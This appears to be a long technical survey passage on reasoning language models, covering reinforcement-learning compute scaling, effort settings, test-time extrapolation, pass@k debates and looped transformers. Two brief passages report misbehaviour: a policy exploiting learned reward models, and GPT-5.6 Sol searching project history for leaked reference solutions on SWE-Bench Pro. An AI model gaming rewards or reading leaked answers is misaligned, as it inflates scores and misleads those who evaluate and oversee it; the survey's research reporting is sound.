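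R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then did more supervised fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because the policy learned to exploit these rewards in long runs. Researchers still disagree about whether such training adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to sample.

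### How performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute

R1-Zero's training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their own study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether early results can predict the outcome of a long run. They fitted this curve to the pass rate R after C units of compute:

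R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run makes 80 per cent of the possible gain by 2 × C_mid, 90 per cent by 3 × C_mid and 99 per cent by 10 × C_mid. Pretraining loss usually follows a power law, but Khatri and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve fitted pass rates more reliably, since a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

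In the largest test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the pass rate over the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. The researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 responses to each, so the prediction applies to new problems of the same kind. Results on the AIME also kept improving, but the researchers didn't claim that the same curve would predict results on other tests.

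The ceiling depended on the training method. Several popular methods levelled off below the group's own recipe, whose fitted ceiling was 61 per cent, and a method that led early could end up behind. Rounding had a surprisingly large effect, because it causes the software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights to compute slightly different probabilities. In an early version of the recipe, using higher numerical precision in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Removing this fix from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Most other components also affected the final recipe's speed more than its ceiling. Estimates of that ceiling from three repeated runs agreed to within about two percentage points.

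Raising the limit on response length during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the best performance the model could reach. The longer limit would therefore produce a better model only for a developer with enough compute to get past the slower start. A larger mixture-of-experts model also passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

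Sampling responses takes a large part of the training compute. Developers can use that sampling compute for more questions or for more attempts at each. Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of responses fixed and varied the attempts per question from 8 to 32, which left the curves almost unchanged. They thought clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to allocate sampling compute.

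### How effort settings control the length of reasoning

Reasoning models now usually let the user choose how much the model reasons. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

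Developers create these settings in quite different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, collect the methods disclosed for several open models:

| Model | How the developer controls effort |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Trains the model to follow effort keywords in its instructions |
| Qwen3 | Interrupts the reasoning during inference when it reaches the budget |
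| DeepSeek-V4 | Trains specialists with different length penalties and context windows, then distils them into one model |
| Kimi K3 | Penalises attempts that exceed a token budget set for each problem, counting tool calls as well as reasoning |
| Inkling | Gives the model a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning and charges a cost per token |

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) lists controllable effort among the main features of Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026 with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. A simple version of the per-token method replaces the reward r with r − c·n, where n is the number of tokens and c is a penalty that falls as the effort value rises. If c is 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.01, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than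 one percentage point. With a tenth of that penalty, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point. The model has to learn when further reasoning is likely to help, and it needs attempts at many effort values to learn how its stopping point should change with effort.

Such a reward concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will still solve at high effort every problem it solves at low effort, as Sun and colleagues point out. The names of the effort settings also mean different things for different models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found that no model used fewer reasoning tokens on average when its effort setting went up, but each model's highest average ranged from 1,076 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7,611 for GPT-5.2 on the same task.

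A hard limit on tokens is a cruder control, because it has no effect until a response reaches it. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one correct answer wrong, while average token use rose by only 2.9. The first increase helped because it let unfinished responses finish, whereas nearly all responses in the second experiment had already finished under the lower limit. Khatri and colleagues softened the effect of a hard limit during training by inserting a sentence telling the model that time was up, after which it had to write its final answer.

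Models can also shorten their reasoning when no setting or limit requires it. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) put several tasks into one prompt and found that models wrote fewer reasoning tokens per task than when given each task alone. Accuracy fell too, especially on tasks that normally need long reasoning. A user who combines ten questions to save time may therefore get less reasoning on each without knowing it.

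### When more reasoning stops helping

Extra reasoning helps most when the model can't yet solve a problem reliably but can make progress on it. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on questions about diagrams, grouped by the complexity class of the calculation they require. TC⁰ and L are the classes defined above, GapL includes calculating determinants, and #P includes counting the solutions to a problem whose solutions are easy to check. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

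| Thinking level | Tokens per question | TC⁰ | L | GapL | #P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1,800 | 100 | 95 | 29 | 26 |
| Low | 7,000 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 41 |
| High | 25,400 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 57 |

The model gained nothing from more thinking in the easiest class and a great deal in the two hardest. The size of the answers also matters, so this result alone doesn't confirm the theory. A tenfold increase in tokens let models handle answers more than a thousand times larger. On 80 matched pairs of problems, extra thinking did not clearly help more on GapL problems than on #P problems, so the complexity class can't explain the whole pattern.

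Sun and colleagues looked for problems that a model solves at low effort and misses at high effort. They tested eight models on AIME 2026, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on two sets of tasks for software agents, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Higher effort often raised the total number of tasks solved, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight tasks and gained five when it went from high effort to the next level up.

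These reversals are weak evidence that more reasoning does harm. A model that answers a question correctly 15 per cent of the time has a 48 per cent chance of at least one success in four attempts. Even with no change in ability, the question would go from solved in one set of four attempts to unsolved in the next about a quarter of the time. The agents ran only once per task at each setting, so chance matters even more. When Sun and colleagues repeated the test on another benchmark with four runs per task, the reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

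Their evidence on cost is stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting they tested. This was partly because the model reasoned longer, and partly because the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, with each call processing the growing record of earlier ones. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

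A model's benchmark score can rise with reasoning effort partly because the model searches more thoroughly for leaked answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment left the reference solutions in each project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read them on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at the highest effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

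One proposal is to start at the lowest effort and try again at the highest only if a check finds the answer wrong. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 per cent and cut its cost by 17.4 per cent. The procedure would be expected to solve more tasks because it allows a second attempt. The saving is the more interesting result, but it requires a reliable check. When models had to choose their own effort from the task description, they did not consistently do better than random allocation.

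In other tests, higher reasoning effort improved results, worsened them or made no detectable difference. On 200 image-based questions about physical mechanisms, *CaveBench* (2026) found that higher effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent and lowered Gemini's from 15.5 to 8.0. It suggests that longer reasoning can draw in more details that the model has misread in the image. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 cases in which it had to decide when to stop, and detected no difference between low, medium and high effort. High effort cost about a third more than low effort and reduced the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds from 99.8 to 91.1 per cent. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 at four effort levels and found that success didn't always rise with effort.

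Larger problems put a different kind of pressure on written reasoning, because there are more places to go wrong. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller networks on R1's reasoning. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking brackets, finding whether a string contains an even number of ones, and picking an item from a list. They fitted the chance of success on a problem of size n with

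p(n) = p_∞ + (p₀ − p_∞) exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy on the smallest problems, p_∞ is the accuracy that remains on very large ones, and ν is the problem size over which accuracy decays. For addition, ν was 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 364 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A constant chance of error on each number in the list could produce such a curve, and these values of ν would then correspond to error rates of about 3.8 and 0.3 per cent. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so a model twice as large could handle lists about 60 per cent longer.

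The number of tokens in correct answers grew as a power of n, and larger models showed little sign of needing fewer tokens than smaller ones. The lack of a clear size effect may be specific to the DeepSeek family, whose members all learned from the same teacher. Across four small models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the more accurate ones used fewer tokens. On mathematics problems, Qwen-4B averaged 6,155 tokens and 65.7 per cent accuracy, while Qwen-4B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters, averaged 3,573 tokens and 71.8 per cent. Training can therefore make reasoning both shorter and more accurate without changing the network's size.

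Newer models also differ in how much more they write when problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems that required increasingly long proofs. The output of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew only modestly and stayed below 20,000 tokens. Qwen3.5's output kept growing as the proofs got longer, but its deductions did not necessarily improve. The length of a model's reasoning is therefore a poor measure of its progress.

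### Gains beyond the budgets used in training

If no attempt in training runs past 100,000 tokens, the reward can't directly shape what the model does after that point. Longer reasoning might still help, for instance if the model has learned to record its progress, check it and start again when an approach fails. It might also lead to repetition or irrelevant text. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes performance that improves with inference compute only up to the largest amount per task that the model used in training from performance that keeps improving beyond that amount, which he calls compute extrapolation.

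A few unusual training tasks shouldn't be able to move the definition's boundary, so Tillman sets it at N FLOPs, where tasks using at most N FLOPs each account for 99 per cent of all the training compute. If nearly all tasks use 10¹⁷ FLOPs and one uses 10²¹, the large task takes as much compute as 10,000 ordinary ones. It therefore stays within the excluded 1 per cent only if the run has at least about a million ordinary tasks. The exact percentage matters little to his argument, as long as the model does almost all its learning on tasks below the boundary.

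He then describes extrapolation by two quantities:

- **Ceiling:** the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If it rises until the model uses 20 times N and then levels off, the ceiling is 20.
- **Slope:** the share of the predicted gain that the model achieves beyond N. Fit a curve f to performance at budgets below N. At a larger budget F, the slope is the number p for which f(N) + p[f(F) − f(N)] comes closest to the measured performance.

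Suppose a model scores 60 per cent at N and its earlier curve predicts 70 per cent at ten times N. If it scores 65 instead, the slope there is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the training budget makes no difference to the trend, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing. Both quantities become hard to interpret near the top of a benchmark. If the curve predicts a rise from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, a few lucky answers can change the slope from 0 to 2. A score that levels off at 100 per cent shows only that the model has solved every problem in the test.

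Testing for extrapolation requires training a model with a known budget and then running the same weights with larger ones. DeepSeek's change at step 8,200 doesn't test this, because training continued with the higher limit. Khatri and colleagues' longer responses don't either, because the model that produced them was trained at that length, 32,000 tokens. Both results show that a larger training budget can raise performance. An experiment that trains for extrapolation would have to reward progress within a short limit, keep that limit throughout training, and measure whether the learned behaviour still helps at several times that length.

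Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little from reasoning beyond their training budgets, and that laboratories began to achieve such extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. He expects it to be easier in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise partial progress. He is inferring this, since laboratories mostly don't publish the budgets used in their training runs, and he acknowledges that the distinction is mostly invisible to outsiders.

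The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the total budget for its test agents from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, performance was still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, extra budget had made little difference until recently. According to The Decoder's report on the study, newer models benefited more from larger budgets than older ones did.

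This fits Tillman's account, but it would also fit models that had trained on tasks of 10 million tokens and couldn't extrapolate at all. AISI compared its budgets with those of other evaluations, which doesn't show how much compute the models used per task in training. If laboratories have lengthened their training tasks over the same period, newer models would gain more from large budgets even with a slope of zero.

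Scores can also rise with the compute budget because a larger budget lets an agent finish longer tasks. AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more compute on a task relative to what a person would cost. An agent that needs a million tokens for a one-hour task and ten million for a ten-hour task uses the same amount per hour of human work. To show that the agent also benefits from longer reasoning on a given task, an evaluator has to compare attempts at the same task that had enough budget to finish.

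## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make existing ones easier to sample?

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning greatly raised R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME. If the base model could have solved the same problems with a few hundred attempts at each, training improved its sampling efficiency. If it would have kept failing, training extended the range of problems it could solve. Anyone with a reliable verifier can compensate for low sampling efficiency by drawing more samples, but that doesn't help with problems the model can't solve.

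Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any correct answer has a nonzero chance under any model, because a language model gives every token some probability. With unlimited attempts and no cut-off on unlikely tokens, even an untrained network would solve every problem. With k attempts, a model mostly misses the problems whose success rate is below about 1/k, so training lets it solve more problems if it lifts more of them above this level than it pushes below it.

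### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, along with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. They tested these on six benchmarks, including MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, and ran similar comparisons on programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version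 solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tracked its progress on MATH500 and on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
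| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the same Omni-MATH problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500. So the drop in pass@256 seems to depend on the algorithm and the length of training, and doesn't automatically follow from rewarding correct answers. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k, presumably because the teacher supplied solutions that the student would rarely have sampled.

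### How solid the crossover is

A pass@k curve reuses the same answers at every k, so a chance dip at k = 100 also appears at k = 101, and ordinary error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, required statistical evidence that a model leads at some small k and trails at a larger one. Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. But these tests could easily have missed real crossovers. For one pair of models, Yang estimated only a 14 per cent chance of confirming a crossover as small as the one in the data, even with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each.

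Token limits can also hide a crossover, because unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model failed to finish 30.6 per cent of its answers, and its trained version, DeepScaleR, failed to finish 12.2 per cent. The two models' curves didn't cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support.

Yang then tested four trained models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. All four had started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so this comparison doesn't involve base models.

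| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

In a separate experiment, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and measured pass@k up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more problems than the starting model at k = 4,096. The confidence bands for the GRPO deficits at k = 4,096 include zero, and the runs lasted only 100 updates. Still, the GRPO models showed no sign of catching up again as the number of attempts increased.

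### Why some problems drop out of reach

If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, a group of 16 training attempts has an 85 per cent chance of containing no correct solution to reinforce. With 256 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 92 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems like this. Training rarely reinforces their solutions, while updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights.

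Suppose a model has two strategies, one that solves 60 per cent of the problems and another that solves the remaining 40 per cent, and it picks each half the time. If training raises the probability of picking the first strategy to 99 per cent, pass@1 rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, but pass@100 falls from 100 to about 85 per cent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses strategies that many problems share and proves that, under a certain condition, every update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem.

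Yang's data show that difficulty alone doesn't determine which problems a model gets worse at after training. The starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the 1,060 problems, DeepScaleR failed to solve 33 that its starting model had solved at least once, and solved about 12 that the starting model had never solved. On the lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished their answers, and more than half of those answers were the same wrong answer. Chance explains some of these losses, since a model can easily miss a rare solution in 128 attempts, but it can't explain all of them. In another test of ProRL, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

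Long training further reduces the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The model began solving some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but stopped solving a larger number, so a falling average can hide real gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Because all eight attempts at each of these problems were wrong, the updates presumably helped by making failed approaches less likely.

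Reinforcement learning lowers pass@k at large k partly because it makes the model's answers less varied. In Yang's experiment, GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 8.6. A higher temperature can restore some variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k.

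### Lucky guesses and rare successes

Guessing can also raise pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Pure guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the correct answers, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

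Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, changed the measure instead. If D of n samples have both a correct answer and correct reasoning, their score is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n−D, K)/C(n, K)

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k increased. They also used a stricter version of pass@k, which counts a solution as a success only if its reasoning is correct too. Another language model judged the reasoning several times for each solution. On this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to k = 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Its advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and absent on Minerva.

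They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and s the share of solutions with sound reasoning. In a large group, GRPO gives sound solutions an average advantage of (1 − s)(α − β)/σ and unsound ones −s(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as α exceeds β, but it favours a faulty shortcut if the shortcut gives correct answers more reliably.

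The stricter measure is meant to exclude the model's lucky guesses, but the judge can make mistakes. If it accepts 5 per cent of unsound solutions, it has a 92 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 50 lucky answers in a large sample. Such errors would raise the base model's score, so they can't explain why it is low. The low score could be partly due to the judge rejecting valid but untidy reasoning. Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossover there. But Yang found no statistically supported crossover on two programming benchmarks with an 8,000-token limit.

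Even with a perfect checker, repeated failure doesn't prove that a success rate is zero. After n failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3 per cent for 1,024 attempts. Yang gives the example of two problems that a model fails 256 times each, which is too few attempts to reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. Over 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent at the higher rate and 4 per cent at the lower.

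Researchers can also overstate what a model can solve by selecting problems after seeing the results. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues selected eight problems that their base model and ordinary RL model had failed in all 16 attempts. Another of their methods, RL-REPLACE, had solved each of the eight at least once. Its accuracy on these problems was 9.4 per cent in the original 16 attempts and 3.6 per cent in a larger sample of 256. The same caution applies to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, whose method solved three problems on the 2025 AIME that neither the base model nor a GRPO model solved.

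### Problems that the starting model never solved

In 2025, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach. Their method, ProRL, trains for more steps on more varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model's reach kept growing on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others. In Yang's results, the released ProRL model lost a little reach in competition mathematics. These findings are compatible because a model can gain reach where it started out weak and lose some where it was already strong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long training run after its base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19. That comparison used a standard recipe, so it is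 weak evidence about ProRL.

Controlled tasks give clearer evidence. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that solutions couldn't have appeared in pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO failed as well, since it had no successes to reinforce. The group then trained in two stages:

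1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. Fully correct programs remained extremely rare.
2. They switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 more steps the success rate stayed below 1 per cent, then it suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

The trained model solved every test problem in the family. The partial credit in the first stage was essential, so the result doesn't show that a right-or-wrong reward alone can do the same. Training failed on a harder family even with partial credit. In a related study of simulated bouncing balls, a model trained on separate skills combined them with 60 to 70 per cent success, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new idea.

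Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols. They then used reinforcement learning with only a right-or-wrong reward for reducing a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved many within 16. It had learned to merge steps, which pretraining had never shown it. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" directly into "a". The token limit made merging necessary because the step-by-step solutions were too long to fit. The pretrained model might have solved some of these problems with a higher token limit, so the study measures what a model can solve within a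 fixed length as well as a fixed number of attempts.

More recent results on practical tasks also suggest that reinforcement learning adds abilities. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that its fine-tuned starting model did not, while the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so part of it might disappear with more sampling.

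*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents continued to outperform their starting models as attempts increased, across three algorithms and several models. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a small gain: the trained agent solved 251 of 300 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 243 for the starting model. *KARL* (2026) found that its trained search agent did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen, but sixteen attempts are too few to show whether training made new problems solvable or just reduced the attempts needed. Agents may benefit more than models trained on mathematics because they must learn to use tools and respond to results, which pretraining text seldom demonstrates in full.

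### How much of the gain comes from writing more

Pass@k counts attempts and ignores their length. If a trained model's answers are 30 times as long, the starting model could make about 30 attempts with the same generation compute. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), estimated how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from this extra length. Let θ be the starting model's weights, θ′ the trained model's, B₀ the starting model's token use and B the trained model's. Ord's split is

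G_θ′(B) − G_θ(B₀) = [G_θ′(B₀) − G_θ(B₀)] + [G_θ′(B) − G_θ′(B₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens, and the second is the gain from longer reasoning. Ord used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the trained model and assumed that the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5 was its starting point. He estimated G_θ′(B₀) by extending the trend in Sonnet 3.7's scores down to the older model's token use.

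| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI compared the starting model to Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off, and attributed about half of the gain to each source. Ord points out that even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the starting model.

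The shares credited to training and inference depend on which change is made first. One could first let the starting model write more, which gives G_θ(B) − G_θ(B₀), and then credit training with the rest. If the older model gained only 3 points on MATH from 30 times as many tokens, this order would give training 31 of the 34 points. Ord himself says that training taught the model to use long reasoning productively, so his second bracket is largely a gain from inference that training made possible. His figures show that most of the improvement requires extra inference each time a user asks a question, but they don't show that training contributed little.

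The data are also limited to one step in one company's models, and the starting model was already a finished assistant. Straight trend lines can't continue near 0 or 100 per cent, although Ord argues that longer reasoning would still have the larger share under a curved trend. If developers distil long reasoning into shorter answers, some of the computation moves from inference to training.

### Open problems and decisive experiments

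By 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. No training text contained these proofs, and a formal checker rules out lucky guesses, so the results demonstrate an ability that benchmark scores can't establish. But that ability belongs to the whole system, which may combine pretrained knowledge, reinforcement learning, very long reasoning, many attempts and a checker. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, a laboratory would have to run the base model in the same system with the same compute and compare the results.

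The argument for sharpening is that RLVR reinforces solutions the model already samples and supplies none from outside. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the starting model often catches up with the trained one within a few hundred attempts per problem. Power sampling, which requires no training, also came close to GRPO on some of these benchmarks.

The argument that reinforcement learning adds abilities is that a base model can be capable of every step in a solution and still have almost no chance of producing the whole. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter proofs raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the long proof 36 per cent of the time. Training has only made the individual steps more reliable, but the model can now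 regularly complete a proof that it almost never completed before. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills that it already had. The dispute is therefore partly about whether "ability" refers to the steps or to complete solutions.

A better test would fix a large set of problems in advance, use answers that a model can't guess, and give both models generous token limits and equal total compute. Yang's calculations suggest spending extra compute on more problems once there are enough attempts at each. For success rates too low to measure directly, researchers could sample from the trained policy π′ and use the identity

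p₀ = E[r(y) π₀(y)/π′(y)], with y drawn from π′

Here p₀ is the base model's success rate, π₀ is the base model's distribution, and r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities of writing each solution. In principle, this method could distinguish a base success rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion without a billion attempts. It would work best on short proofs and programs, because the ratios vary enormously for long texts and a limited sample tends to miss solutions that are likely only under the base model.

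## Running the same layers more times at inference

A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it generates the next token. This gives it more rounds of computation without adding parameters, whereas a model that reasons in writing gets more rounds by generating more tokens. Whoever runs the looped network can set the number of loops at inference, but in language models, running many more loops than in training has so far improved results little.

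### A forward pass with loops

Looped language models usually have three parts. A prelude of ordinary layers turns the text into vectors, a recurrent block of layers runs repeatedly, and a coda of ordinary layers produces the next-token probabilities. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, describe a forward pass with T loops as follows:

1. The prelude P reads the tokens s and computes e = P(s), with one vector for each position.
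2. The hidden state h₀ starts as random noise.
3. The recurrent block R computes h_{t+1} = R(h_t, e), and does this T times.
4. The coda C turns the final state into probabilities, p = C(h_T).

The block receives e again at every loop, which researchers call input injection. Without it, the hidden state would have to preserve the question while changing at every loop. Some networks add e to the state, while others join the two vectors and multiply the result by a learned matrix.

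Repeating a layer takes as much computation as running a new one. A network with two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers stores the weights of eight layers, but when the looped layers run four times, it does as much computation as a 20-layer network.

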